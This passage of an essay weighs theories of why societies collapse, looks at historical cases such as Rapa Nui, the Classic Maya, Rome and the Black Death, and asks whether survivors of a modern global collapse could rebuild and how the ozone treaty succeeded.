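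Goldstone's main example is the English Civil War. England's population roughly doubled between the 1520s and 1640, while the real wages of building workers fell by about half. University enrolments rose, and the first two Stuart kings roughly doubled the number of peers, partly by selling titles. Charles I ruled without Parliament for 11 years, but in 1640 he had to recall Parliament because he couldn't afford his war with the Scots. Fighting between king and Parliament began in 1642.

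Many historians give more weight to religion and to the difficulty of ruling three kingdoms with different churches. The Scots had rebelled over a new prayer book, and population growth did not obviously cause that rebellion. In the 1590s, harvests were terrible when real wages were already very low, yet no civil war followed. Turchin's supporters can answer that the elite was less crowded then and the crown's credit was better. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards, so researchers need to test the theory using measures they have fixed in advance.

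Turchin has run one such test himself. In 2010 he predicted in *Nature* that political instability in the United States and western Europe would rise over the following decade, and American unrest did increase. This counts in his favour, but one successful forecast of a broad trend can't show that his three pressures caused the unrest.

The historical pattern of violence is also weaker evidence for Turchin's theory than it looks. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) describes a model with no wages, taxes or debt. People on a grid copy their neighbours' opinions, popular opinions spread more easily, and nobody returns to an opinion they have given up. Somebody invents a new opinion once per round. These rules produce long calm periods that end in sudden takeovers, much like the waves of unrest in China and the United States. Jochim and Bornholdt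 don't present this as a refutation of Turchin, and the opinions in their model can stand for rival elites. But if such a simple process produces waves, the waves alone aren't enough to confirm that population, elite numbers and state debt cause them.

Jochim and Bornholdt also tested whether violence clusters in time. They counted events in five-year periods and measured the correlation between each period and the next. The correlation was about 0.65 for both China and the United States, but at most 0.32 in the 11 European records, which go back to ancient Greece. The European data are sparse and include some non-violent disturbances, so real waves of violence may not show up in them. Still, they give little independent support to a theory that Goldstone developed largely from European cases.

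### Kemp and the fragility of unequal societies

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp, who built the MOROS dataset, argues that large hierarchies, which he calls Goliaths, weaken themselves by taking too much from the people beneath them. He thinks they arose where people depended on resources that others could see, steal and store, such as grain, where a few could control the best weapons, and where the rest had nowhere to go. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025), a review in the Canadian magazine *The Tyee*, gives the example of Egypt, where desert on both sides of the Nile made it hard to leave.

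In Kemp's account, rulers extract wealth, which gives them the power to extract more, so inequality grows. Inequality then encourages corruption, rivalry within the elite and careless use of land, while ordinary people lose their reasons to support the state. Eventually a drought or invasion brings down a state that might once have withstood it. Kemp takes the idea of elite rivalry from Turchin and also includes the falling return on energy that Tainter discusses.

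Rome is a leading case for Kemp as well as Tainter. Conquest made the Roman elite rich while leaving enough for others that taxes stayed low. Later, the remaining neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering, like many of the Germanic peoples, or too strong, like Sasanian Persia. The elite kept enriching itself, but now at the expense of the empire's own population. Tainter also considers the end of conquest, but he focuses on how much the empire cost to run rather than on who got the money.

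In a passage that Kilian quotes, Kemp gives the average life of a state as 326 years, but only 155 for empires that covered more than a million square kilometres. The gap is surprising because a state that ends early seldom has time to grow that large. But the figures don't show that inequality was the cause, because Tainter would also expect very large empires to be fragile, since distant frontiers are expensive to hold.

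Kilian finds the book heavily documented and generally persuasive, but values it less for "absolute accuracy" than for changing how readers see their own society. Accuracy matters more if we use the theory to judge whether a state is in danger. One problem is that high inequality could be a result of long survival. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that inequality tends to grow during long periods of stability and usually falls only through great violence, plague or state collapse. If so, most states will be unequal shortly before they end, whether or not inequality contributed.

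Another problem is that height may be a poor measure of extraction. Kemp says that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell, which fits the idea that the empire had been taking their food. In 2019 Willem Jongman and colleagues also found that Romans got shorter as the empire's population grew and taller as it shrank. But they found signs that diets improved while people were getting shorter, and they attributed the loss of height to diseases that spread through crowded towns and long-distance trade.

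Peregrine's study of the sixth-century cold period gives Kemp better evidence. It partly avoids Scheidel's problem because the societies it compares faced roughly the same shock. But Peregrine measured who held power, not how much wealth they took. Kemp also accepts that less extractive states can often afford only smaller armies, which leaves them more exposed to conquest. Equality could therefore help protect a society from revolt and drought while making it more vulnerable to its neighbours.

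Some mathematical work seems to support Kemp more strongly. Akhavan and Yorke studied a model called HANDY, in which commoners gather all the food and elites control its distribution, taking more per person than commoners get. They proved that both groups must die out if the elite's numbers always grow at least as fast as the commoners' and are still growing when the commoners' numbers have levelled off. The elite's share of the population keeps growing until the commoners can't feed everyone.

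The proof depends heavily on the assumptions that elite families never become commoners and that nobody plans ahead. Real elites often lose their wealth, and their poorer descendants go to work. Akhavan and Yorke acknowledge that their results may not apply to societies that can manage their population and resources. They also define collapse as everyone dying, which is much worse than what happened after Rome fell.

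### Feedback loops and what a model can show

Roman thinks the best explanations connect several causes in feedback loops, in which two or more quantities keep affecting each other. The economist Thomas Malthus described one in 1798. When a population grows, there is less food for each person, so growth slows or reverses. In 1965 Ester Boserup added a loop that works the other way, in which population growth leads people to find ways to grow more food. The Maya built terraces and reservoirs as their population grew, but over a longer period they were still limited by what their land could support. Population growth can therefore lead to a solution and, in a later century, to a crisis.

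This improves on a list of causes because it explains how a society became vulnerable. But a diagram with enough arrows between population, food, taxes and war can fit any history. Roman therefore wants researchers to turn the loops into equations, though he warns that a model with many adjustable numbers can amount to little more than curve fitting.

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, did this for Tainter's theory. Their model society has 400 members in a random network, and everyone starts as a worker. In each period, total output is

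E = R × (L + C^1.05)

where *R* is the state of the harvest, a random number that is usually close to 1 and never above it. *L* is the number of workers on their own, and *C* is the number linked to at least one administrator, who makes them more productive. Administrators produce nothing themselves. Whenever output per person falls below 1, the society turns one more worker into an administrator, permanently.

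The first few appointments help a lot. If ten administrators can reach all 390 remaining workers, output in a perfect period is about 1.31 per person, compared with 1 when there are no administrators. But a worker who already has one administrator gains nothing from a second, so later appointments only remove workers. Once there are 100 administrators and 300 workers, output is slightly less than 1 per person even in a perfect period. From then on, the society misses its target every period and appoints another administrator each time, until no workers are left.

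Schunck and colleagues found that a society in their model can delay or avoid collapse by making administrators better at raising output or by letting people switch roles at random. If each member has at least a 1 in 400 chance of switching per period, the society can last a very long time. This threshold follows from the model's rules, so it is weak evidence for the benefits of social mobility. The society appoints at most one administrator per period, and if everyone were an administrator, a 1 in 400 chance of switching would return about one to work per period. A society can also survive in the model without meeting its needs. In one example with more switching, slightly over half the members are administrators and output is about 0.5 per person, half of what the society is supposed to need.

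The model shows that Tainter's reasoning is consistent, and that a society can ruin itself through decisions that looked sensible at first. It can't test whether real societies behave this way, because Schunck and colleagues assumed the most important parts. They built in the diminishing returns and gave the society no way to dismiss administrators except through random switching. They defend the second assumption by saying that Tainter found little deliberate simplification in history, but Byzantium shows that it can happen.

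The model by Bardi and colleagues shows why a curve that matches Tainter's theory doesn't establish what caused a society's decline. It follows resources as they pass into the economy, then into a bureaucracy, and finally into pollution. Production plotted against the size of the bureaucracy rises and then falls, roughly as Tainter proposed. Halving the bureaucracy during the decline doesn't restore the earlier prosperity, because the resources have gone. But a simpler version with only resources and an economy produces a similar curve, so the same pattern can come from a costly bureaucracy or from resource depletion.

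### Evidence that would separate the theories

Tainter, Diamond, Turchin and Kemp all think the same shock can destroy one society and leave another standing, depending on their condition when it arrives. All but Diamond also trace a society's weakness largely to its successes, which are solved problems for Tainter, peace and population growth for Turchin, and conquest for Kemp. If any of them is right, a long record of surviving invasions is weaker evidence than it seems that a society will survive the next one, because it may have had larger reserves or fewer internal enemies during the earlier ones.

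They disagree about what we should find in the decades before a collapse, and about which reforms would have helped.

| Theory | What should come before collapse | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Government costs rise while each addition achieves less | Societies often collapse while they still have large reserves and cheap government |
| Diamond | People keep damaging practices after a workable alternative is known | Societies that changed in time collapse as often as those that did not |
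| Turchin | Wages fall, more people compete for elite posts, and state debt grows | Civil wars are just as common when these pressures are low |
| Kemp | Extraction and inequality rise, and public support falls | Equal and unequal states do equally well under similar shocks |

The most useful cases would be societies that meet some of these conditions but not others. A society with an expensive government but little inequality should be fragile if Tainter is right and fairly resilient if Kemp is. Tainter would expect cuts to administration to help even if the rich kept their wealth, while Kemp would expect little improvement unless extraction also fell. For Turchin, it matters whether the reform reduces competition for elite posts. Cutting the number of officials could save the state money and still make a revolt more likely, because more ambitious people would be out of a job.

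In practice these conditions often occur together. The eastern and western halves of the Roman Empire had similar institutions around 400, but several differences between them could explain why the West fell first. The richest western senators owned far more land than most of their eastern counterparts, which might support Kemp's explanation. But the East also had richer provinces, and the walls of Constantinople protected its route to Asia. To separate these influences, historians would need comparable figures on taxes, wages, elite numbers and inequality for many states, including those that faced severe shocks and survived.

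## How bad were the famous collapses, and did people recover?

Many archaeologists now think that the famous collapses were mainly political and that most people lived through them. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection of essays edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee in response to Jared Diamond, makes the case for this view. Resilience summarises its thesis as the claim that the supposed collapses were periods of reorganisation and decentralisation. Guy Middleton argues in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that collapse usually ended a state or a style of rule, while the population and much of its culture carried on.

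Karl Butzer took a more guarded view in *Collapse, Environment, and Society* (2012), which compared five Old World cases and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. He also found that population decline accompanied or followed the breakdown, so he revises ideas about the speed and causes of collapse more than about how much people suffered.

If the revisionists are right that few people died, the failures on record were milder than critics of the argument from precedent assume. But mild collapses are poor evidence that a society can recover from a disaster that kills most of its people.

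### Rapa Nui

The best-known story of self-destruction comes from Rapa Nui, or Easter Island. According to the "ecocide" theory, Polynesian settlers cut down the island's palm forest while their numbers grew to about 15,000, and famine, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, which would mean the population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent.

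The high estimate of the starting population is doubtful. Some estimates of the early population depend on how much land the islanders covered with rock gardens, fields where they spread stones to improve the soil. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* concludes that earlier surveys greatly overestimated this area and calls the argument for a population of 17,000 problematic. If the island never had more than a few thousand people, a crash isn't needed to explain what the Europeans saw.

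Radiocarbon dates have led researchers to opposite conclusions about Rapa Nui. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) added up 244 dates and found population declines before European contact, which it linked to a drier climate and less food per person. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues, 2021) replied that the supposed population peak around 1500 was probably an artefact. Researchers convert radiocarbon ages into calendar years with a calibration curve, and the usual way of summing dates creates a spike where the curve is steep. The curve is steep between about 1375 and 1500, so the sum could rise and fall there even if the population stayed the same.

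DiNapoli and colleagues then fitted four models to 201 dates. In the simplest, the population grows towards a fixed limit. In the others, forest cover, climate or both can also affect its growth. All four showed growth until the first Europeans arrived in 1722. There were too few dates to tell which model was best, so drought and deforestation may have had some effect, but none of the fitted effects was large enough to cause a major decline.

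Genetic evidence doesn't depend on the calibration curve. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) analyses the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. People in a small population share many recent ancestors, so variants at different places in the genome occur together more often. Researchers can use these associations to estimate how the breeding population changed over time. The islanders' ancestral population was smallest about 800 years before they were born, not long before Rapa Nui was settled, and then grew steadily.

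Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested the ecocide theory by simulating populations with and without a crash in the 1600s. Simulations without a crash fitted the genomes best, and those in which half or less of the population survived did not fit. This is strong evidence against a loss of 80 or 90 per cent, but much weaker evidence against a loss of, say, a quarter.

Life on the island may still have become harder. Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) reports that a drought lasting more than a century began around 1550 and cut rainfall by an estimated 600 to 800 millimetres a year. The islanders built fewer ceremonial platforms and developed a contest that awarded power for athletic skill instead of ancestry. These changes are difficult to date, and DiNapoli and colleagues cite evidence that platform building continued steadily after 1722.

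The island's documented catastrophe came later, in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the population. Smallpox then reduced the number of islanders to about 110, a fall of more than 96 per cent from the 3,000 or so of the previous century.

### The Classic Maya

The revisionist view fits the Maya less well, because a change of rulers alone would not explain why countryside stayed empty for a thousand years. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* describes political upheaval, abandonment and depopulation in the large southern cities between about 800 and 1000 CE. Rulers put up fewer dated monuments and had stopped by 998. *Archaeological landscape, settlement dynamics, and sociopolitical organization in the Chactún area* reports that airborne laser scanning around the city of Chactún revealed a landscape that people had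 thoroughly reshaped, then left practically undisturbed after the collapse.

People did better elsewhere. Some northern states grew while the south declined, even though the north is drier. *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* describes communities that stayed through the crisis by building on raised ground in a river wetland, where they had water, food and a transport route. Later Maya centres still had large populations, and *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* says their government was more collective than that of the Classic kings.

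The growth of the north suggests that drought was not the only cause. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* adds that the timing of rain mattered as well as the amount. A farmer who plants at the wrong time can lose a crop even in a year with enough rain. A mineral deposit from a cave in Belize indicates that seasonal rainfall became much less predictable between 700 and 800, when political institutions began to break down.

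The Maya survived as a people. Millions of people speak Mayan languages today, and *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá* found genetic continuity between 64 children who died there around 500 to 900 CE and people who live in the region now. But we can infer little from this continuity about how far the population fell, because the survivors' descendants could show it even if nine in ten people had died.

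A different genetic study, *Demographic History of Indigenous Populations in Mesoamerica Based on mtDNA Sequence Data*, does estimate changes in population size. It dates the start of a decline among the Maya of Yucatán to about 625 years ago, around the fourteenth century, and treats this as practically coinciding with the Classic collapse. But people had left the southern cities long before then, so the result is poor evidence about how many people the collapse killed.

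Even a very large population decline need not have meant mass death. A region that loses four-fifths of its people over 200 years shrinks by only about 0.8 per cent a year. Emigration and smaller families could account for much of this loss, and so could repeated famines. Archaeologists can't yet say how much each contributed.

### The end of the Bronze Age

Around 1200 BCE several states in the eastern Mediterranean broke down within a few decades. The Hittites abandoned their capital in Anatolia, fire destroyed most of the Mycenaean palaces in Greece, and attackers ruined the rich Syrian port of Ugarit. In *1177 B.C.* (2014) the archaeologist Eric Cline blames drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion, revolt and disrupted trade together. These states depended on one another for grain and metals, including the tin they needed for bronze, so trouble in one place quickly hurt the others.

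Cline's sequel, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), describes how differently societies fared after the collapse. Assyria and Babylonia kept their kings, scribes and administrations. Egypt survived but lost its possessions in the Levant. The Phoenician cities on the coast of modern Lebanon prospered, partly because larger competitors were gone.

Greece did much worse. Its palace economy disappeared, and so did Linear B, the script palace clerks used for accounts. Greek speakers then had no writing for roughly four centuries. Archaeologists find far fewer settlements from this period and often suggest that the population fell by around half. That figure is very uncertain, because people who moved from stone-built towns to scattered wooden houses would have left less to find.

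Greek farmers had never used Linear B, and they kept their language and many of their gods, which supports the revisionist view. But the loss of writing shows how easily a society can lose a skill that only a few specialists have. Once there were no palaces to employ clerks, nobody had a reason to train new ones.

### The western Roman Empire

Historians have argued for decades about how bad the fall of Rome was. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) encouraged them to see the centuries around the empire's end as a transformation, in which Christianity, Latin and much of Roman law survived under new kings. Bryan Ward-Perkins replied in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that this view leaves out a severe fall in living standards.

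Ward-Perkins draws his evidence from ordinary objects. Under the empire, even peasants in many regions used well-made pottery and had tiled roofs. In Britain, after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century, people soon stopped making pots on a wheel, building with mortar and using coins for everyday purchases. Cattle also became smaller. He argues that the British economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans arrived.

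He attributes this to specialisation. A family in Roman Britain could buy good pots from a distant workshop, so few people nearby knew how to make them. When the roads became unsafe and the army stopped spending money, the workshops closed, and the family could not easily go back to local potters. A region that had never relied on the workshops would have lost much less.

Some of the disagreement is about which people and places to study. In *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005), Chris Wickham accepts that trade became simpler but links this partly to weaker landlords, who took less from the peasants. A family could have worse pots but keep more of its grain. Britain was also an extreme case. Italy and Gaul kept more of their towns and crafts, and much of the eastern Mediterranean stayed prosperous into the sixth century. Ward-Perkins is persuasive about what people owned, but pots and tiles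 are much weaker evidence of how freely they lived.

### Did ordinary people gain?

Kemp goes further than most revisionists, arguing in *Goliath's Curse* that early states often did little for their subjects except tax, conscript and enslave them, and that an empire's conquests were usually bloodier than its fall. Collapse could cancel debts and free people from forced labour. He makes an exception for regions that depended on imperial trade, which suffered when it stopped. He also doesn't think a collapse today would be good for most people.

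The physical evidence for gains after a collapse comes largely from skeletons, which suggest that people in several regions grew taller. Adult height reflects both food and illness in childhood, so people can be shorter because of disease even when they eat well, as the Roman evidence showed. A change in burial customs can also make later skeletons look healthier when nobody's life has improved, for example if rich people switch from cremating their dead to burying them.

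Skeletons also come only from the dead, which creates a problem that James Wood and colleagues called the "osteological paradox" in 1992. Disease usually takes time to mark bones, so a child who dies within days leaves a clean skeleton, while one who survives for years may leave a damaged one. A cemetery with more damaged skeletons can therefore belong to the healthier community.

Survivors may also differ from the people who died. In a 2014 study, Sharon DeWitte compared skeletons from London cemeteries and found that people tended to live longer after the Black Death than before it. Better food may explain this, but the plague may also have killed the frailest people first. Either way, averages for a later generation leave out everyone who died in the disaster. Bones also can't show whether a person was free or in debt.

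### The Black Death and the depopulation of the Americas

If most people survived the famous collapses, we need other cases to see what happens when a large share of a population dies. Estimates of the share of Europe's population killed by the Black Death between 1347 and 1353 range from about a third to 60 per cent. The losses were uneven. In 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues used pollen from 261 sites to track changes in farming, and found sharp declines in areas including Scandinavia, France and central Italy, but little change or even growth in much of central and eastern Europe.

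England lost close to half of its people to the plague, yet its government kept working. In 1349, while the plague was still spreading, the king issued an order to hold down wages, and Parliament strengthened it in 1351. Manor courts recorded tenants' deaths and found new tenants. England was fighting in France again within a few years. Courts and tax offices could continue because enough trained people usually survived to fill the vacancies.

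During the Black Death, Christians in many towns accused Jews of spreading the disease and murdered them, including hundreds or more in Strasbourg in February 1349. Over the following century, landowners in England had to compete for labourers, so real wages rose strongly and serfdom gradually disappeared. The historian Stuart Borsch found that in Egypt, by contrast, the plague left too few villagers to maintain the irrigation canals, and farming suffered for generations.

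The losses were greater in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues combined many regional estimates in 2019 and concluded that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population had fallen by around 90 per cent by 1600. The starting figure is uncertain, with plausible values from about 45 to 78 million. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from the Old World caused most of the deaths, but war, enslavement, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics much worse. People driven from their fields, for example, could not feed or nurse the sick.

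The Aztec and Inca empires fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies within about 50 years of Columbus's first voyage. Smaller institutions often lasted longer. In central Mexico, many Nahua towns kept their own councils, lands and written records under Spanish rule. The Spanish kept the Inca system of labour service but used it to send men to the silver mines. Elsewhere, whole peoples and languages disappeared.

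Europeans after the Black Death did not also face conquest by a distant power with better weapons, as people in the Americas did, so comparing the two cases doesn't establish that institutions can survive the loss of half a population but not of nine-tenths. The Americas do show that disease, war and hunger together can kill far more people than any one of them would alone. This is one of the worst cases on record for the argument from precedent, because the threat was new to the people who faced it and they had little time to learn.

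### How long recovery took

The length of a recovery depends on what we want people to have recovered.

| Case | What people lost | Recovery | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece after 1200 BCE | Palaces, writing and perhaps half the population | About 400 years for writing | The Phoenician alphabet and trade |
| Southern Maya lowlands | Cities and most of the population | Parts stayed almost empty for 1,000 years | Places to move to in the north and on the coast |
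| Western Roman Empire | Central government, long-distance trade and many crafts | Several centuries, depending on the region | Trade and learning from Byzantium and the Islamic world |
| Europe after the Black Death | A third or more of the population | Roughly 150 to 300 years for population | Trade with regions that lost fewer people |
| The Americas after 1492 | About 90 per cent of the population | Centuries, and never for some peoples | Very little, since the newcomers did much of the harm |

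Populations can recover surprisingly quickly if the cause of the deaths ends. At a growth rate of 0.5 per cent a year, a population that has lost half its members needs about 140 years to regain its old size, and one that has lost 90 per cent needs about 460. Europe recovered more slowly than this after 1353, partly because plague kept returning. England did not regain its old population until the seventeenth century.

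Knowledge can be harder to replace. The Greeks regained writing by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, which was much easier to learn than Linear B. Western European scholars recovered many Greek works from Arabic translations and Byzantine copies. The Rapanui had no outside source from which to recover what they had lost. Their script, rongorongo, became unreadable after the raids and epidemics of the 1860s, and nobody has deciphered it since.

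The table lists outside help in every case except those where outsiders caused much of the damage. Survivors of a global catastrophe could not count on such help. People have sometimes managed without it. They invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and writing in at least Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, but those inventions took thousands of years.

### Would survivors of a global collapse rebuild?

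In a 2020 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction. The worst disaster she considered would kill 99.99 per cent of people and leave about 800,000 alive. She thought extinction within a generation or so would be unlikely even then. The survivors would be scattered widely, and most groups would have to fail separately for the species to end. They could also live for a time on food and tools left behind while they learned to farm, fish or forage.

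At the same growth rate of 0.5 per cent, 800,000 people would need about 1,800 years to become eight billion, which is a short time for a species. But Rodriguez's argument is mostly about survival, and people could survive for millions of years without ever rebuilding an industrial society.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord considers recovery likely even after a severe global collapse. He points out that Europe kept its civilisation through the Black Death, and that farming and cities arose independently in several places. Survivors would also have advantages over the first farmers, such as domesticated crops, books, and metal already mined and refined.

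Kemp is less confident, as is Haydn Belfield in his chapter for the collection *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). One worry is that earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to start without it. This would probably slow recovery more than prevent it. Much accessible coal remains, and people can make charcoal or use water power, but nobody has built an industrial society mainly on those two.

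Another worry is that people in rich countries may lack the skills to feed themselves after a collapse. Most Roman subjects were farmers and could feed themselves when the shops closed. In rich countries today, only a few people in a hundred work in farming, and most of them rely on machines, fuel and purchased seed. Ward-Perkins's account of Roman Britain describes, on a small scale, what can happen when people depend on distant specialists. But hundreds of millions of small farmers in Asia and Africa still work with few machines, so these skills are unlikely to disappear everywhere.

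Modern weapons are harder to find a historical parallel for. The survivors of a fallen ancient empire had swords and bows, but a state that collapsed today could leave nuclear warheads or dangerous pathogens to whoever seized the sites that held them. Kemp therefore thinks we can't expect a modern collapse to be as mild as many ancient ones.

He also stresses that the world's economies depend closely on one another. Factories often keep less than a month's supply of important parts, and in 2011 floods in Thailand caused a worldwide shortage of hard drives. Trade makes local disasters easier to survive, since a country with a bad harvest can buy grain abroad, and it presumably helped the eastern Mediterranean states in the same way before 1200 BCE. The danger is a shock that disables most suppliers at once.

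### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what a worldwide loss of electricity would do to the food supply. A solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a cyber-attack or an extreme pandemic might cause such a loss. The study covers wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet.

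They divided the world into grid cells about nine kilometres wide at the equator. For each crop, they estimated how yield varies with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while allowing for climate and soil. The model has the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is an input or a local condition and each *β* measures its effect. Because the left side is a logarithm, losing an input cuts yield by a percentage, not by a fixed number of tonnes. Moersdorf and colleagues then reduced the inputs to see what yields the model would predict.

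In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. They can't use irrigation that depends on powered pumps. From the second year the stocks are gone, and farmers rely on draft cattle and their manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
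| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

The detailed results therefore show a long-run fall in yields of 35 to 48 per cent, which Moersdorf and colleagues round to 40 to 50 per cent in their conclusion. Yields could fall by up to 75 per cent in parts of central Europe. In Africa they would fall by only about 26 per cent on average, because farmers there use fewer industrial inputs today.

A fall of this size would not automatically starve half the world. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that for every 100 calories the world's crops produce, people eat about 59, including those that reach them as meat, milk and eggs. Most of the rest goes into animal feed and biofuel. If production of all crops fell by 35 to 48 per cent, 52 to 65 calories would be left. That could come close to what people eat now if they ate almost all of it directly and could move it to where it was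 needed. Moving it would be very hard without electricity. Global food reserves usually last four to seven months, so people would have little time to reorganise.

The true losses would probably be worse than the model predicts. It compares places that use many inputs today with places that use few, where farmers already have suitable tools, seeds and experience. A farmer in Iowa who lost his tractor would have none of these. Moersdorf and colleagues could not include seed supply, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge, and they assumed there would be enough carts, ploughs and trained animals. An earlier estimate based on pre-industrial yields was a fall of 60 per cent. The model also has some odd results, such as higher rice yields without pesticides, so its figures are best treated as rough.

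*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which farming stops completely but industry survives. It focuses on the United States, which has much more stored food per person than most countries and makes a wide range of industrial goods. The stores would give the country time to scale up other ways of producing food, even if it could not trade. But this depends on working factories and power stations, just as the survivors in Moersdorf and colleagues' model depend on fields that can still grow crops. A large nuclear war could damage both at once by destroying industry and darkening the sky. Neither study estimates how many people would survive that.

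## Were the global dangers of the past century solved or survived by luck?

No global collapse has happened since 1945, although people have gained several new ways to cause one. Defenders of the argument from precedent often point to the ozone layer, smallpox and nuclear weapons. These cases come closer to existential scale than the fall of any ancient state because the dangers were global. They support the argument only if people's actions, rather than luck, explain the outcomes, and the evidence for that is much stronger in some cases than in others.

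### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers liked these gases for spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they are stable and not poisonous. But stable gases last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

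Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

By the end of the 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned most CFC sprays. Other uses kept growing, and producers objected that nobody had measured any damage. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third in roughly a decade. Models had predicted a slow thinning around the world, and nobody had expected a hole. Scientists later found that chlorine from CFCs does far more damage on the surfaces of clouds that form in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere.

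Governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months before Farman's paper. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* describes the convention as a framework for research and observation, and it set no limits on production. The limits came with the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years.

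Halving CFC use would not have been enough, because chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere. But the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten the rules as the science improved. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and their first substitutes. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) explains that hydrofluorocarbons do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

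Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the UN's Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have come about a third of the way back from their peak around 2000. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

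The ozone hole varies enough from year to year that a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air there cold. If ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, the 2026 hole would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger.

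The ozone layer may take longer to recover than the 2022 dates suggest. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are now delaying the recovery. The delay could be as long as a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which also names space debris as a cause.

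### Why the ozone treaty worked

The damage was measurable, and measurement also helped governments enforce the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Such checks depend on monitoring stations, which are scarce in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they renewed the treaty's fund but could not agree on how to run new stations.

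The treaty also affected few producers. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. These companies could profit from selling replacements, so a ban that also applied to all their competitors threatened them much less than a ban in one country.

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans but not in refrigerators and electronics. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and returned to it when regulation looked likely again. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that many alternatives appeared only after the treaty gave industry a reason to look for them. This supports Julian Simon's view that people find substitutes when they have an incentive, though here the incentive came from a law rather than a rising price.

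Finally, the harm was slow enough to allow correction. Governments could agree on a weak treaty in 1987 and strengthen it in 1990 because three more years of emissions did limited damage.

Many of the same governments tried a similar approach to climate change in the same period, signing a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with limits in 1997. But almost every business and household burned fossil fuels, and for many uses there was no cheap replacement. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990. So the success with ozone probably owed more to the features of that problem than to a general skill at solving global problems.

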